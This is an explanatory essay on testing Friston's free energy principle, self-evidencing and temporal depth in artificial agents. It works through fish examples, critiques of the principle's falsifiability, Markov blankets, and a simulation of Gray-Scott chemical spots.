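# Testing Friston's account of self-evidencing and agency in artificial agents

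## What do self-evidencing and temporal depth mean?

The free energy principle is a theory of what things must do to keep existing. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it as an account of the brain and later extended it to anything with a boundary, including cells, organisms, societies and, by the same reasoning, machines. According to the principle, a thing that lasts behaves as though it were collecting evidence for a model of its surroundings. This is called self-evidencing. Nearly everything that lasts would qualify, so Friston adds a condition to distinguish agents. An agent has a model that predicts the future, including the consequences of the agent's own actions. The model's temporal depth is how far ahead it predicts.

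Neither self-evidencing nor temporal depth is defined in terms of neurons or living tissue, so both ought to apply to a robot or a language model. Engineers can copy, rewind and take apart artificial systems in ways that biologists can't with an animal. Whether this makes the account testable depends on what it claims, and the claims rest on a short chain of definitions. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start by assuming that a thing exists and ask what follows from that, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do to exist.

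### From a model to free energy

A generative model is a probability distribution over both the observations a system receives and the hidden causes that produce them. It combines a prior, which gives the probability of each cause before any observation, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation under each cause. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston insists that he uses "model" only in this sense.

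Suppose a fish is in either deep or shallow water and can sense only whether the water is cold. The probability of cold is 0.8 in the deep and 0.2 in the shallows, and the fish's model starts with even odds on the two depths. These probabilities form a tiny but complete generative model.

Now the fish feels cold. The probability of cold under the model is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The surprisal of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, here −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Surprisal measures how untypical an observation is, not how startling it feels. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) also uses a fish as an example. Fish are typically in water, so being out of it has high surprisal, and a fish that stays out soon dies.

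Working out surprisal means adding up over every possible hidden cause. With two causes that is trivial. With many interacting causes the sum can grow exponentially, and no brain could do it directly. Variational free energy, F, gets round the difficulty:

F = surprisal + divergence between approximate belief and exact belief

A "belief" here is a probability distribution over the hidden causes. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Because this divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprisal.

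Bayes' rule gives the exact belief after the fish has felt cold: 0.8 for deep water and 0.2 for shallow. If the fish's brain encodes 0.8/0.2, the divergence is zero and the free energy is 0.693, the same as the surprisal. If the brain has not updated and still encodes 0.5/0.5, the divergence is 0.223 and the free energy is 0.916. No belief gives a free energy below 0.693. The fish can reach the right belief without knowing the surprisal, because the free energy F also equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) under q(s), the approximate belief about hidden state s. Here p(o, s) is the generative model's probability for the state and the observation together. The fish already has both q(s) and p(o, s), so it only needs to adjust its belief until F stops falling.

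This quantity is different from thermodynamic free energy, and no instrument can measure it. Buckley and colleagues point out that it depends on someone interpreting certain physical variables as encoding a belief and a model. A different interpretation may give a different number.

Statisticians use free energy because their beliefs are only approximate. In their 2022 derivation from the physics of randomly fluctuating systems, Friston and colleagues instead define the belief that a thing's internal states encode as the exact conditional distribution over what lies outside. The divergence is then zero by definition, and free energy equals surprisal. They ask whether calling this inference is mere "teleological window-dressing", and reply that the most likely paths of such a system match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy readings. That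 mathematical connection is real, but finding a belief correct is not very informative if it is correct by definition. The approximate version is more useful for an artificial agent because the divergence might turn out to be large.

### Where "self-evidencing" comes from

The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel used it in 1965 for an explanation whose main evidence is the thing it explains, and Jakob Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* (2016) brought it to neuroscience. Hohwy's example is a footprint in the snow outside a window. A burglar would explain the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for a burglar. This circularity is harmless, and people reason this way all the time. It becomes vicious only if someone doubts the evidence itself. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the print, the burglar hypothesis can't help answer the neighbour,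 because it depends on the same print.

Hohwy puts the brain's model in place of the burglar hypothesis and sensory input in place of the footprint. A model that keeps predicting its input well keeps raising the evidence for itself. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability of the data under it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lowering surprisal raises the evidence. The "self" in "self-evidencing" refers to this loop, in which a model raises the evidence for itself by predicting its input. In a later book, *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), Hohwy explicitly treats the self in the ordinary sense as only a part of the larger model. A self-evidencing system need not have any concept of itself or any wish to survive.

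Hohwy also identifies the agent with the model, so input that supports the model becomes evidence that the agent exists. For a fish, survival and evidence for the model usually go together, since a fish with persistently surprising input will not live long. Software can keep running even when its model predicts badly. A weather program raises the evidence for its model with every good forecast, but it will run just as long if its forecasts are bad, unless somebody switches it off.

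In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), Friston uses the word more widely, calling any system self-evidencing if it keeps returning to a characteristic set of states. He contrasts a drop of oil in water, whose size one can measure every few minutes, with a drop of ink, which disperses before the second measurement. The oil drop drifts back towards the states it is likely to occupy, so on average it moves from less probable states to more probable ones, which means it lowers its surprisal. Friston grants that this may sound trivial, and the 2022 paper describes the talk of self-evidencing as "somewhat poetic".

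Friston says that an oil drop behaves "as if" it were inferring, because the equations for its motion are mathematically equivalent to equations for inference and can be read either way. This is a weaker claim than saying that a brain has a model of its world, but in his recent book, Hohwy also takes self-evidencing to hold of every self-organising thing. In his view, it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved it and others did not. Others doubt that such a general principle can tell us much about living beings. A 2026 symposium of the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind paired Hohwy's book with Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive*. Nave, who writes in a tradition that ties the mind to the living body, concludes that the principle does not illuminate the sort of beings we are.

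### Acting and planning

So far the fish has only changed its beliefs. That can remove the 0.223 nats of divergence but cannot reduce the 0.693 nats of surprisal. To reduce surprisal, the fish has to change what it senses by swimming.

Suppose the fish belongs to a deep-water species whose model gives the deep a prior probability of 0.9. Cold now has probability 0.74 and surprisal 0.301, while warmth has probability 0.26 and surprisal 1.347. A fish in warm water can make its input less surprising by diving. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that a system can lower free energy by changing its beliefs to fit its input or by changing its input to fit its beliefs. Active inference is the family of models built on this rule. These models need no separate reward signal. The fish's expectation of cold water serves as its goal, and Buckley and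 colleagues describe such expectations as in effect encoding an organism's desires.

Diving because the water is warm right now takes no foresight. Choosing between two places to dive does, and here free energy is no use, because it is a function of an observation and the fish has not yet made one. Active inference therefore brings in a second quantity, expected free energy, which scores each possible course of action u by what the model predicts would follow. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, write it as risk plus ambiguity:

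G(u) = D_KL[ Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c) ] − E_Q[ ln P(o | s) ]

The first term is the risk. It is the divergence between the observations o that the agent predicts if it does u and the observations that its preferences c lead it to expect. The second term, with its minus sign, is the ambiguity: how surprising the observation would be on average even to someone who knew the hidden state s. The lower the total, the more likely the agent is to take that course. (In full there is also a term that favours actions from which the agent would learn the parameters of its own model.)

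Let the fish's preferences be 0.9 for cold and 0.1 for warm. Diving takes it to deep water, where it predicts cold with probability 0.8. The risk is 0.044, the ambiguity is 0.500 and G is 0.545. If it rises to the shallows, the ambiguity is the same but the risk is 1.363, so G is 1.863. The fish dives because diving has the lower G.

The ambiguity term matters when preferences do not settle the choice. Imagine two unfamiliar bays, in each of which the fish has an even chance of ending up deep or shallow. In the first, temperature depends on depth as before. In the second, a current has mixed the water, and cold has probability 0.5 at any depth. The fish predicts the same mixture of cold and warm in both, so the risk is 0.511 either way, but the ambiguity is 0.500 in the first bay and 0.693 in the second. The fish therefore chooses the first bay by a margin of 0.193 nats, which is the amount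 of information about depth it can expect to get from the temperature there. Curiosity of this sort follows from the formula without anyone adding it separately, and it is one of the main attractions of active inference for people who build agents.

In the 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues note that expected free energy, unlike free energy, is not a bound on surprisal. They derive it only for what they call precise particles, whose own states hardly fluctuate at random. They also measure risk over states of the outside world, whereas the formula above measures it over observations. Showing that a system lowers its free energy therefore doesn't show that it lowers its expected free energy, and an experimenter has to specify which version is at issue.

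### The virus and the vegan

We cannot define an agent by a principle that also applies to oil drops. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on theories of agency, lists the free energy approach among those that universalise agency, because it treats free energy minimisation as sufficient for agency. Friston had already recognised this problem. His 2018 essay is mainly about consciousness, and its conclusions on that topic are far more contentious than its argument about agency, which does not depend on them.

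The essay compares a virus with a vegan. Both keep to their characteristic states and, in Friston's terms, minimise surprise, but they differ in what their models cover. A person acts in light of an action's consequences, and inferring those requires a model that extends into the future. Friston says such a model must also extend into the past, because the present has to fall within the period it covers. He calls this temporal thickness. A system with a thick model can compare the futures that would follow from different actions and pick the action with the least expected surprise. Expected surprise is uncertainty, so the system will act to find things out as well as to avoid harm. Friston thinks this has all the hallmarks of agency and proposes to call such systems agents.

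Friston interprets natural selection as a form of inference too, in which each kind of organism is a hypothesis about what can survive in its niche. But natural selection happens among competing organisms that exist now, whereas an agent selects internally among futures that have not happened.

Friston argues that a system with a thick model will minimise expected surprise because a system that chose otherwise could not exist. At most, this shows that a lasting system's choices must mostly turn out well. That could be due to foresight, good habits or a forgiving environment, and telling these apart requires examining the system.

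Friston also offers a looser sign of temporal thickness, which is how long a system takes to return to the same state. He contrasts his own attendance at midnight mass every Christmas with viruses, which don't celebrate birthdays. This would mislead as a measure, because a comet can take 76 years to return and plans nothing. The length of a cycle is irrelevant to the argument, which rests on a model of the consequences of one's own actions.

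### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

The 2018 essay draws a single line. Five years later Friston and colleagues drew two, which gives three grades of behaviour.

Reactive behaviour brings about a set point or a fixed trajectory without anticipating the consequences of action. Their example is a thermostat. They also classify model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. In this kind of trial-and-error training, an agent learns a stored value for every action in every state, then takes the action with the highest value.

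Sentient behaviour depends on planning. The agent has beliefs about the future sensory consequences of each course of action, and is more likely to choose a course of action with lower expected free energy (G). Insects might be capable of sentient behaviour in this sense.

Intentional behaviour adds an end state that the agent means to reach. This goal is a hidden state of the world, not an observation. The agent chooses its moves using −G − H, where H penalises moves that would put the goal out of reach. It finds those moves by working backwards from the goal. It marks every state from which it can reach the goal in one step, then every state from which it can reach those in one step, and so on until the marked region includes its current state. Mammals might behave like this.

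"Sentient" is a technical term in this scheme. It entered the discussion through a 2022 experiment in which a culture of neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong, and several scientists objected to the word. Friston and colleagues responded by defining it narrowly, and they leave open whether the definition implies anything about felt experience. The usage has also changed. In the 2018 essay, Friston calls both the virus and the vegan sentient creatures, but under the 2023 definitions a thermostat is not sentient, and presumably neither is a virus. Temporal depth, as the 2018 essay uses the term, marks the boundary between reactive and sentient behaviour.

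These grades concern how a system picks its actions, so behaviour alone may not reveal them. A well-trained lookup table can match a planner in every situation it has met. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change the situation or inspect the system's internal workings. Reaching a distant goal doesn't imply deep search either, because an agent that works backwards from the goal can reach it while looking only a few steps ahead. Friston and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method.

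Some of the paper's conclusions about machines follow from its definitions alone. The authors write that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour, which is plausible for the model-free kind they describe. But in model-based reinforcement learning, the agent plans with a model of its environment, so it does not fit their definition of the reactive grade. They also write that an "unexplainable neural network" could not act intentionally because it lacks a precise model of hidden states, but whether a given trained network lacks one is surely a question for experiment.

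### Three claims in one

Calling an artificial system a self-evidencing agent involves three claims about it, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One requirement of the theory is that the system has the right boundary, called a Markov blanket. This is a set of states that, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent. In a fish, the sense organs and muscles are natural candidates. It is much less clear what the blanket would be for a program that shares its hardware with many others.

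Another claim is that the system minimises free energy. This presupposes a boundary and a generative model, and adds that free energy falls as the system updates its beliefs and acts. The last claim, that the model has temporal depth, is about what the system represents and how it uses those representations.

A system can minimize free energy without having temporal depth. A thermostat's corrections lower free energy under a suitable model, but the thermostat does not consider possible futures. A chess program does compare the futures that would follow from its moves, which is close to Friston's description of an agent, but nobody needed free energy to build it and it is hard to see what its blanket would be. An experiment showing that a language model plans would therefore support the claim about depth, but not the claims about free energy or blankets. Finding that a network does not plan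 would not count against the free energy principle either, because Friston also applies the principle to things that do not plan, such as a virus.

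## If the free energy principle cannot be false, what is there to test?

In their 2022 derivation, Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" because it follows from a definition of what a thing is. They write that the principle isn't falsifiable as mathematics, though its application to a particular class of systems may be. Anyone testing the account on a machine therefore has to know which of its statements could turn out wrong.

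### The comparison with least action

Friston and colleagues compare the principle with Hamilton's principle of least action. In classical mechanics, every path a thrown ball might take has an action, which is the total over time of the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy. The ball takes a path whose action barely changes if the path shifts slightly, and this is usually the path of least action. Anyone who knows the ball's mass and the pull of gravity can use this principle to compute the flight. Friston and colleagues think the free energy principle works the same way. It predicts nothing about a given agent until someone writes down a generative model for that agent, which commits them to a specific theory that can be false.

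Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, had already rejected the comparison with least action. They agree that no experiment could refute the free energy principle, but they point out that "least action" covers both the mathematics linking an action to equations of motion and the claim that real physical systems obey such equations. That claim could have been wrong. Some conceivable systems move in ways that no action yields, and systems that lose energy to their surroundings are still hard to describe with an action. If most of physics had been like that, least action would have been a curiosity. The free energy principle cannot fail in this way, because an analyst has to know how a system moves before identifying the free energy that its motion reduces.

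Millidge and colleagues think Noether's theorem is a closer analogy. According to the theorem, symmetries of a physical system correspond to conserved quantities. For example, if the laws stay the same over time, energy is conserved. The theorem holds whatever the world is like, and physicists use it routinely. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may be the better analogy, and they credit Millidge with it.

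Millidge had seen least action differently a year earlier. In a blog post, *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), he supposed that one could find a suitable action for any motion, so least action couldn't strictly be falsified either. He invented a "Principle of Prime Action", which says that every particle moves so that its action is a prime number. With enough ingenuity one could fit this to any trajectory, but the formulas would probably be hideous, while those of least action are short and simple. He proposed judging such principles by their simplicity, the discoveries they lead to and how many real systems they cover. His later view of least action is sounder, but the three criteria don't depend on which view is right.

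Researchers can test whether the free energy principle applies to a particular system. Its derivation assumes, among other things, that random fluctuations have no memory, that the system and its surroundings together settle into a steady state, and that a Markov blanket separates the two. No animal meets the steady-state condition exactly, since animals age and die. The principle might still hold approximately when violations are small, just as astronomers can treat planets as points with almost no loss of accuracy. In 2020, Millidge wrote that nobody knew whether it would. Friston's group has since recast the principle in terms of paths instead of steady states, which relaxes that condition. If a robot badly violated the remaining conditions, the principle would still be true but would not apply to that robot.

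Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, draws the distinction more generally. A principle is a set of consistent statements in a formal system, and only its mathematics has to be sound. A theory ties those statements to observations, and it fails if the observations contradict it. Gershman has no objection to the free energy principle as a principle, but he finds that as a theory it has no fixed set of distinctive claims. Its claims vary with the assumptions added to it.

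### Why sensible behaviour always fits

The complete class theorem, a statistical result that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, shows that an agent has to meet few conditions to be described as minimising free energy.

Imagine a fish that feeds in open water where a pike may or may not be near. If a pike is near, the fish sees a shadow with probability 0.8. If not, it sees one with probability 0.2. It can hide or feed. Feeding with a pike near costs 1, hiding from nothing costs 1 (a missed meal), and the other two combinations cost nothing. A decision rule says what to do after each observation, and there are four:

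| Rule | Average cost if a pike is near | Average cost if none is near |
|---|---|---|
| Always feed | 1 | 0 |
| Always hide | 0 | 1 |
| Hide only after a shadow | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hide only when there is no shadow | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last rule is foolish, because hiding after a shadow does better whether or not a pike is near. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The other three rules are admissible.

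Suppose the fish has a prior probability p that a pike is near. Always feeding has an average loss of p, always hiding has an average loss of 1 − p, and hiding only after a shadow has an average loss of 0.2 whatever p is. So always feeding is best if p is below 0.2, always hiding is best if p is above 0.8, and hiding only after a shadow is best in between. Each admissible rule is the best rule for some prior, and the theorem generalises this. *On Experiments* (2025) states that, in practice, picking an admissible rule is equivalent to picking a prior and minimising average loss under it.

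The reason is geometric, and *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches it. Plot each rule as a point, with its cost in one state of the world on the horizontal axis and its cost in the other on the vertical. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. Admissible rules lie along the lower left edge of this area, and through any point on that edge one can draw a straight line that the area doesn't cross. The slope of the line gives the prior. (With infinitely many states the proof needs some technical conditions, such as costs that vary continuously.)

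Gershman shows that if a system's beliefs can take any form, minimising free energy gives exactly the same beliefs as Bayes' rule. Active inference treats the agent's goals as outcomes it expects, so an analyst can turn any cost into an expectation by treating costly outcomes as improbable. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) show in *What is value* that prior beliefs can reproduce any optimal policy. A sensible agent is therefore Bayes-optimal for some prior, and a Bayes-optimal agent minimises free energy under some model.

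This leaves the description with almost no content. If we fix how bad each outcome is for the agent, it rules out only foolish behaviour like the fourth rule. Usually nobody knows how bad each outcome is for an agent, and if the analyst may choose that too, the fourth rule is optimal for a fish that likes being caught and missing meals. It is also optimal for a fish that takes shadows as a sign of safety.

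*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) uses the theorem to argue that any neural network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing variational Bayesian inference. This slightly overstates the result, since a network may settle on a rule that another rule outperforms, in which case it is optimal only for some other cost function. The paper also states the main limitation, that the theorem doesn't specify the form of the generative model. It then derives a particular model for a particular class of networks, and only this part makes a claim that an experiment could contradict. *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (Isomura, 2024) extends the argument to Turing machines and so to arbitrary algorithms, which means that the description can't distinguish an agent from a program that sorts a list.

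### Two fish that behave alike

Suppose an observer watches a fish for a week and sees it hide after every shadow and feed the rest of the time. At least two quite different fish would behave this way.

Fish A believes a pike is near with probability 0.5, and assigns a loss of 1 to being caught and a loss of 1 to missing a meal. Fish B believes a pike is near with probability 0.1, and assigns a loss of 9 to being caught and 1 to missing a meal. In active inference, these losses can be expressed as preferred probabilities, with each outcome's probability proportional to e raised to minus its loss. Fish A's preferred probabilities are then 0.21 for being caught, 0.21 for missing a meal and 0.58 for neither. Fish B's are 0.00009, 0.27 and 0.73.

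Expected free energy, G, is risk plus ambiguity. There is no ambiguity here, because the action and the pike's whereabouts together settle the outcome.

| Fish and observation | Belief that a pike is near | G if it hides | G if it feeds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shadow | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.85 | Hide |
| A, no shadow | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.25 | Feed |
| B, shadow | 0.31 | 0.39 | 2.47 | Hide |
| B, no shadow | 0.03 | 1.16 | 0.43 | Feed |

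Both fish minimise expected free energy and behave identically, so an observer can't tell whether either fish is nervous or just careful.

Less consistent behavior wouldn't help either. Suppose the fish picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to minus G, so that it sometimes feeds under a shadow. The observer has two frequencies to explain, one with shadows and one without, but for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, some pair of costs reproduces both exactly.

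Friston, Adams and Montague acknowledge that different combinations of prior and cost can produce the same decisions. They propose dropping costs and expressing everything as prior beliefs, including the agent's beliefs about what it will do. They argue that this also removes a circularity in theories of reward, where behaviour maximises value and value is whatever behaviour maximises. The change makes the notation tidier, but it moves the analyst's freedom into the prior instead of removing it. They add that priors can specify movements, such as the rotations in walking and handwriting, that no value function of states can, so the analyst has more freedom than before and the framework rules out less behaviour.

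### The critics' case and the reply

Steven Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), accepts that the principle is true but argues that it is not useful. Anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, which are roughly that a thing keeps itself intact and in a steady condition. One could say the same of Noether's theorem, but a physicist who tried to avoid that theorem would keep needing it. Byrnes, a physicist by training, has found every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without free energy.

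He also checks whether people are wrong to claim that the principle implies organisms do X, by trying to imagine a very simple thing that keeps itself intact without doing X. In the discussion under his post, he applies this test to the claim that agents learn a model of their environment in order to minimise free energy. A creature that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to learn, yet the principle would still cover it. That particular organisms learn a model is therefore a separate hypothesis, which may be false of some.

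Byrnes's other examples concern whether the principle is useful. In the active inference reading, a thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* develops this kind of reading for the standard industrial feedback controller. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, or if the heater can come on only once an hour. He says an engineer who thinks in terms of feedback can answer at once, but doubts that anyone who thinks in terms of predictions could. He also objects to using one word for what a thermostat does and what a weather computer does, since only the weather computer produces a signal now that matches something later. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a much angrier preprint, likewise argues that the principle relabels ordinary feedback control,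 and calls the principle fundamentally unscientific.

The point about prediction is the most serious of these for anyone studying agency. The free energy principle alone covers both a thermostat and a planner. Friston separates them by distinguishing reactive from sentient behaviour, but that distinction comes from planning with expected free energy.

Defenders mostly accept that the principle cannot be false and put the testable content elsewhere. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) treats active inference as a theory that the principle inspired, and says the usual derivation of active inference from the principle is unconvincing. Active inference is a process theory, meaning a proposal about how a given system does what the principle describes. It adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions, and either addition could be wrong about a given agent. The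 reply also points out, fairly, that engineers understand thermostats because they designed them. Nobody has a comparable wiring diagram for a brain or a large trained network. Byrnes would rather use reinforcement learning to describe a lizard that moves between sun and shade. The reply recommends finding out which algorithm predicts the lizard's behavior better.

Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, reports much the same distinction, in which the principle is a mathematical construct and active inference is the falsifiable part. He also notes that some researchers worry that active inference differs too little from its competitors for its predictions to count.

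Predictive coding shows how added assumptions give a process theory testable content. On this theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send errors up. Gershman lists what Friston's group had to assume to derive it: a model with a hierarchy of causes, beliefs that treat those causes as independent and have bell-shaped distributions, a particular approximation to free energy, and a system that reduces free energy in small downhill steps. Together, these assumptions lead to claims about neurons that go beyond Bayes' rule, and Gershman thinks experiments have amply supported them. Ignoring how causes depend on one another also leads to systematic errors, such as beliefs that depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and people make some of the same errors.

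Testing process theories does not test the free energy principle because, as Millidge and colleagues observe, these theories neither require the principle nor support it. A successful active inference model of a robot would be evidence about that robot, but neither its success nor its failure would show whether everything that lasts gathers evidence for its own model.

### What a real test needs

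A result counts for or against active inference in a given agent only if the researchers fix the generative model before they see the data, use it to predict behaviour they have not yet seen, intervene on the agent after predicting the effect, and compare the model with a rival that could outperform it.

Fixing the model means fixing all of it, including the likelihood, the priors, the preferences, the form that beliefs may take and the rule that turns G into action. If the preferences stay open, researchers can choose between fish A and fish B after seeing the behaviour, and one of them will always fit. They can estimate some parts of the model from data, provided they then freeze those estimates and test the model on other data. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers’ assumptions* warns that working out afterwards what a brain region was predicting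 risks a circular "just-so story". The same risk arises with an artificial network whose designers did not specify what it should represent.

Predicting unseen behaviour requires new situations, not just more of the old ones. The two fish would still be tied after another week in the same water, however many shadows passed.

An intervention can distinguish fish A from fish B. An observer can move the fish to a pond where a pike is near a tenth of the time, and leave it there long enough to learn this. If it is fish A, its prior will fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A shadow will then raise its belief in a pike only to 0.31, and since it minds being caught no more than missing a meal, it should stop hiding. Fish B already had the right prior, so it should behave as before. The observer can write down both predictions before the move. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* describes a similar neural test, in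 which it would count against predictive coding if disturbing a higher brain area left the error responses in lower areas unchanged. Interventions can also test whether a quantity that an analyst calls a belief has a causal role inside the agent, which behaviour alone can't show. If it does, changing it should change what the agent does next, by roughly the amount that the model implies.

The rival model matters because a model can predict well for reasons that have nothing to do with free energy. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* counts it against a predictive coding explanation if reinforcement learning or another competitor consistently accounts for the same data more simply. Researchers need to build the rival as carefully as the favoured model, give it as many chances to fit, and choose a task where the two make different predictions. According to the reply to Byrnes, active inference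 becomes a standard form of reinforcement learning when observations are free of noise and the agent's internal workings don't fluctuate. A task that meets those conditions couldn't distinguish the two models.

The choice between two unfamiliar bays, one where temperature reveals depth and one where it doesn't, is closer to the test an experimenter wants. As Gershman points out, an agent that plans for reward also values information, but only if it can use the information later. If the fish will never be able to act on what it learns, a reward planner with the same preferences has no reason to favour either bay, while an active inference agent still prefers the informative one by 0.193 nats. A rival model with a curiosity bonus would also prefer that bay, so the experimenter would have to include that model in the comparison and fix the size of its bonus in advance.

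## Does an artificial agent have the boundary the theory requires?

Friston's account covers only things with a Markov blanket, the boundary that makes inside and outside statistically independent once it is known. For internal states μ, external states η and blanket b, this means:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

In the earlier example, the fish sees a shadow with probability 0.8 if a pike is near and 0.2 if not. A neuron behind its eye fires with probability 0.9 after a shadow and 0.1 otherwise. The neuron then fires with probability 0.74 when a pike is near and 0.26 when none is, so its firing carries information about the pike. The eye is a blanket between the neuron and the pike because an observer who already knows there was a shadow learns nothing more about the pike from the neuron, which fires with probability 0.9 whether or not the pike is there.

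A fish also acts, so the theory divides the blanket into sensory and active states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, lay down which states may directly influence which:

| States | In a fish | What may directly influence them |
|---|---|---|
| External | Water, pike | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | Eyes, skin | External, sensory and active states |
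| Active | Muscles | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal | Brain | Sensory, active and internal states |

The brain and the pike can affect each other only through the senses and the muscles. The random disturbances acting on the four groups must also be independent of one another.

These rules do not guarantee independence at any single moment. Suppose the shadow crossed the eye a second ago. The eye now registers nothing, but the brain is still alert and the pike is still near, so the brain carries information about the pike that the present state of the eye does not. If we had a complete record of what the eyes and muscles have done, the brain's alertness would add nothing. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, concludes that a thing's boundary should be defined over such records, or paths, rather than momentary states. Defenders of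 the theory disagree about how much difference this change makes. Da Costa writes that a system with a blanket over paths often has one over states too, while Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write that it generally does not.

### Strange particles

The same division of states gives the theory a structural criterion for agency. Friston and colleagues call anything with a blanket a particle. Some particles are inert and have no active states. Others act but are strongly affected by random fluctuations. Among those that act and hardly fluctuate, some are "strange" particles, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. In the table, this removes "active" from the last row.

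The internal states of a strange particle respond only to the senses, so any beliefs they encode must cover the particle's own actions as well as the outside world, since both are hidden causes of what it senses. A strange fish, for example, senses water moving past and food arriving, but has to infer why because it has no direct access to what its muscles did. Friston and colleagues suggest that such a fish believes it moves through the water in a lucky way that brings food to its mouth. Its muscles make this belief come true without the fish knowing that it is swimming.

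Anyone with a wiring diagram could check this criterion, which makes it attractive for artificial agents. But it is separate from temporal depth. Friston's account deliberately leaves open how far ahead a particle's model reaches, and it allows for particles that respond largely by reflex. The criterion also depends heavily on labels. A robot whose planner receives the motor currents directly would count as ordinary, while one that has to watch its own arm through a camera would count as strange, even if the two planned equally well. An analyst could reclassify the first robot as strange by calling the motor current a sense.

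### How common are blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for blankets in the simplest systems that might have them, in which each variable responds weakly to a weighted sum of the others plus noise. The required independence between inside and outside held only for a very narrow range of parameters, where sensing and acting mirrored each other in a way that is highly unusual for living things. Otherwise, correlations travel round the loop of sensing and acting and outlast the boundary state that carried them. They expected nonlinear systems to do no better, because stronger interactions make the inside and outside harder to separate.

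Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that the absence of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and work out when it does. This depends on circulating flow, the part of a system's motion that carries it around among equally probable states rather than towards more probable ones. If no circulation links one group of states to another, the blanket is guaranteed. If some does, there is a blanket only if a sum of products cancels. They argue that in a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, most of the terms are zero and the sum will usually vanish. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states more boldly that blankets are rare in small linear systems but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems.

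This reply is convincing for states that are far apart. It is weaker for two states on either side of the same patch of boundary, because both interact with that patch and the terms need not be zero. *On Bayesian Mechanics* also defines "things" by their blankets, so a counterexample would not count as a thing, which raises the familiar worry that the theory is unfalsifiable. Still, the two camps expect different results from a large, nonlinear system with local interactions, so a simulation can test their predictions.

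### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, ran such a check in October 2026, using a simulation of two chemicals on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points. A substrate flows in everywhere at a steady rate, and an activator converts it into more activator, spreads and decays. At certain settings, the activator forms round spots that grow, split in two, compete for substrate and die. The spots resemble simple organisms and interact only with their immediate surroundings, so they seem good candidates for having a Markov blanket.

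Pearson measured the average level of activator in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. He treated the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge, as the blanket. Friston's criterion also requires a slowly changing boundary and a directed exchange across it, and the spots met both conditions reasonably well. They moved only about 3% of their radius in the time the background takes to settle. Substrate always flowed in and activator always flowed out, though this nearly follows from how Pearson outlined the spots.

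The independence condition failed. Over about 96,000 observations, the correlation between the levels inside and outside was −0.24, and holding the flux fixed weakened it only to −0.19. Another 2,500 runs, across three sets of simulations, gave similar results. Holding the flux fixed removed 38 to 40% of the variance that the inside and outside share linearly, but a blanket should remove nearly all of it.

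Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are fully independent.

| What the observer knows | Information shared by inside and outside | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.075 nats | |
| Flux across the edge | 0.130 nats | Up 73% |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 nats | Down 19% |

Knowing the flux made the inside and outside more dependent on each other because flux is a collider, a variable that two others jointly cause. Suppose the levels inside and outside are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the flux is the inside level minus the outside level. If the flux is zero, the two levels must be equal, so anyone who knows one knows the other. On average, knowing the flux raises the information the two levels share from zero to 0.347 nats. Real diffusion also depends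 on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Anyone testing an artificial agent could make the same mistake by treating prediction error as the boundary, since it is the difference between what the agent predicted and the input it received.

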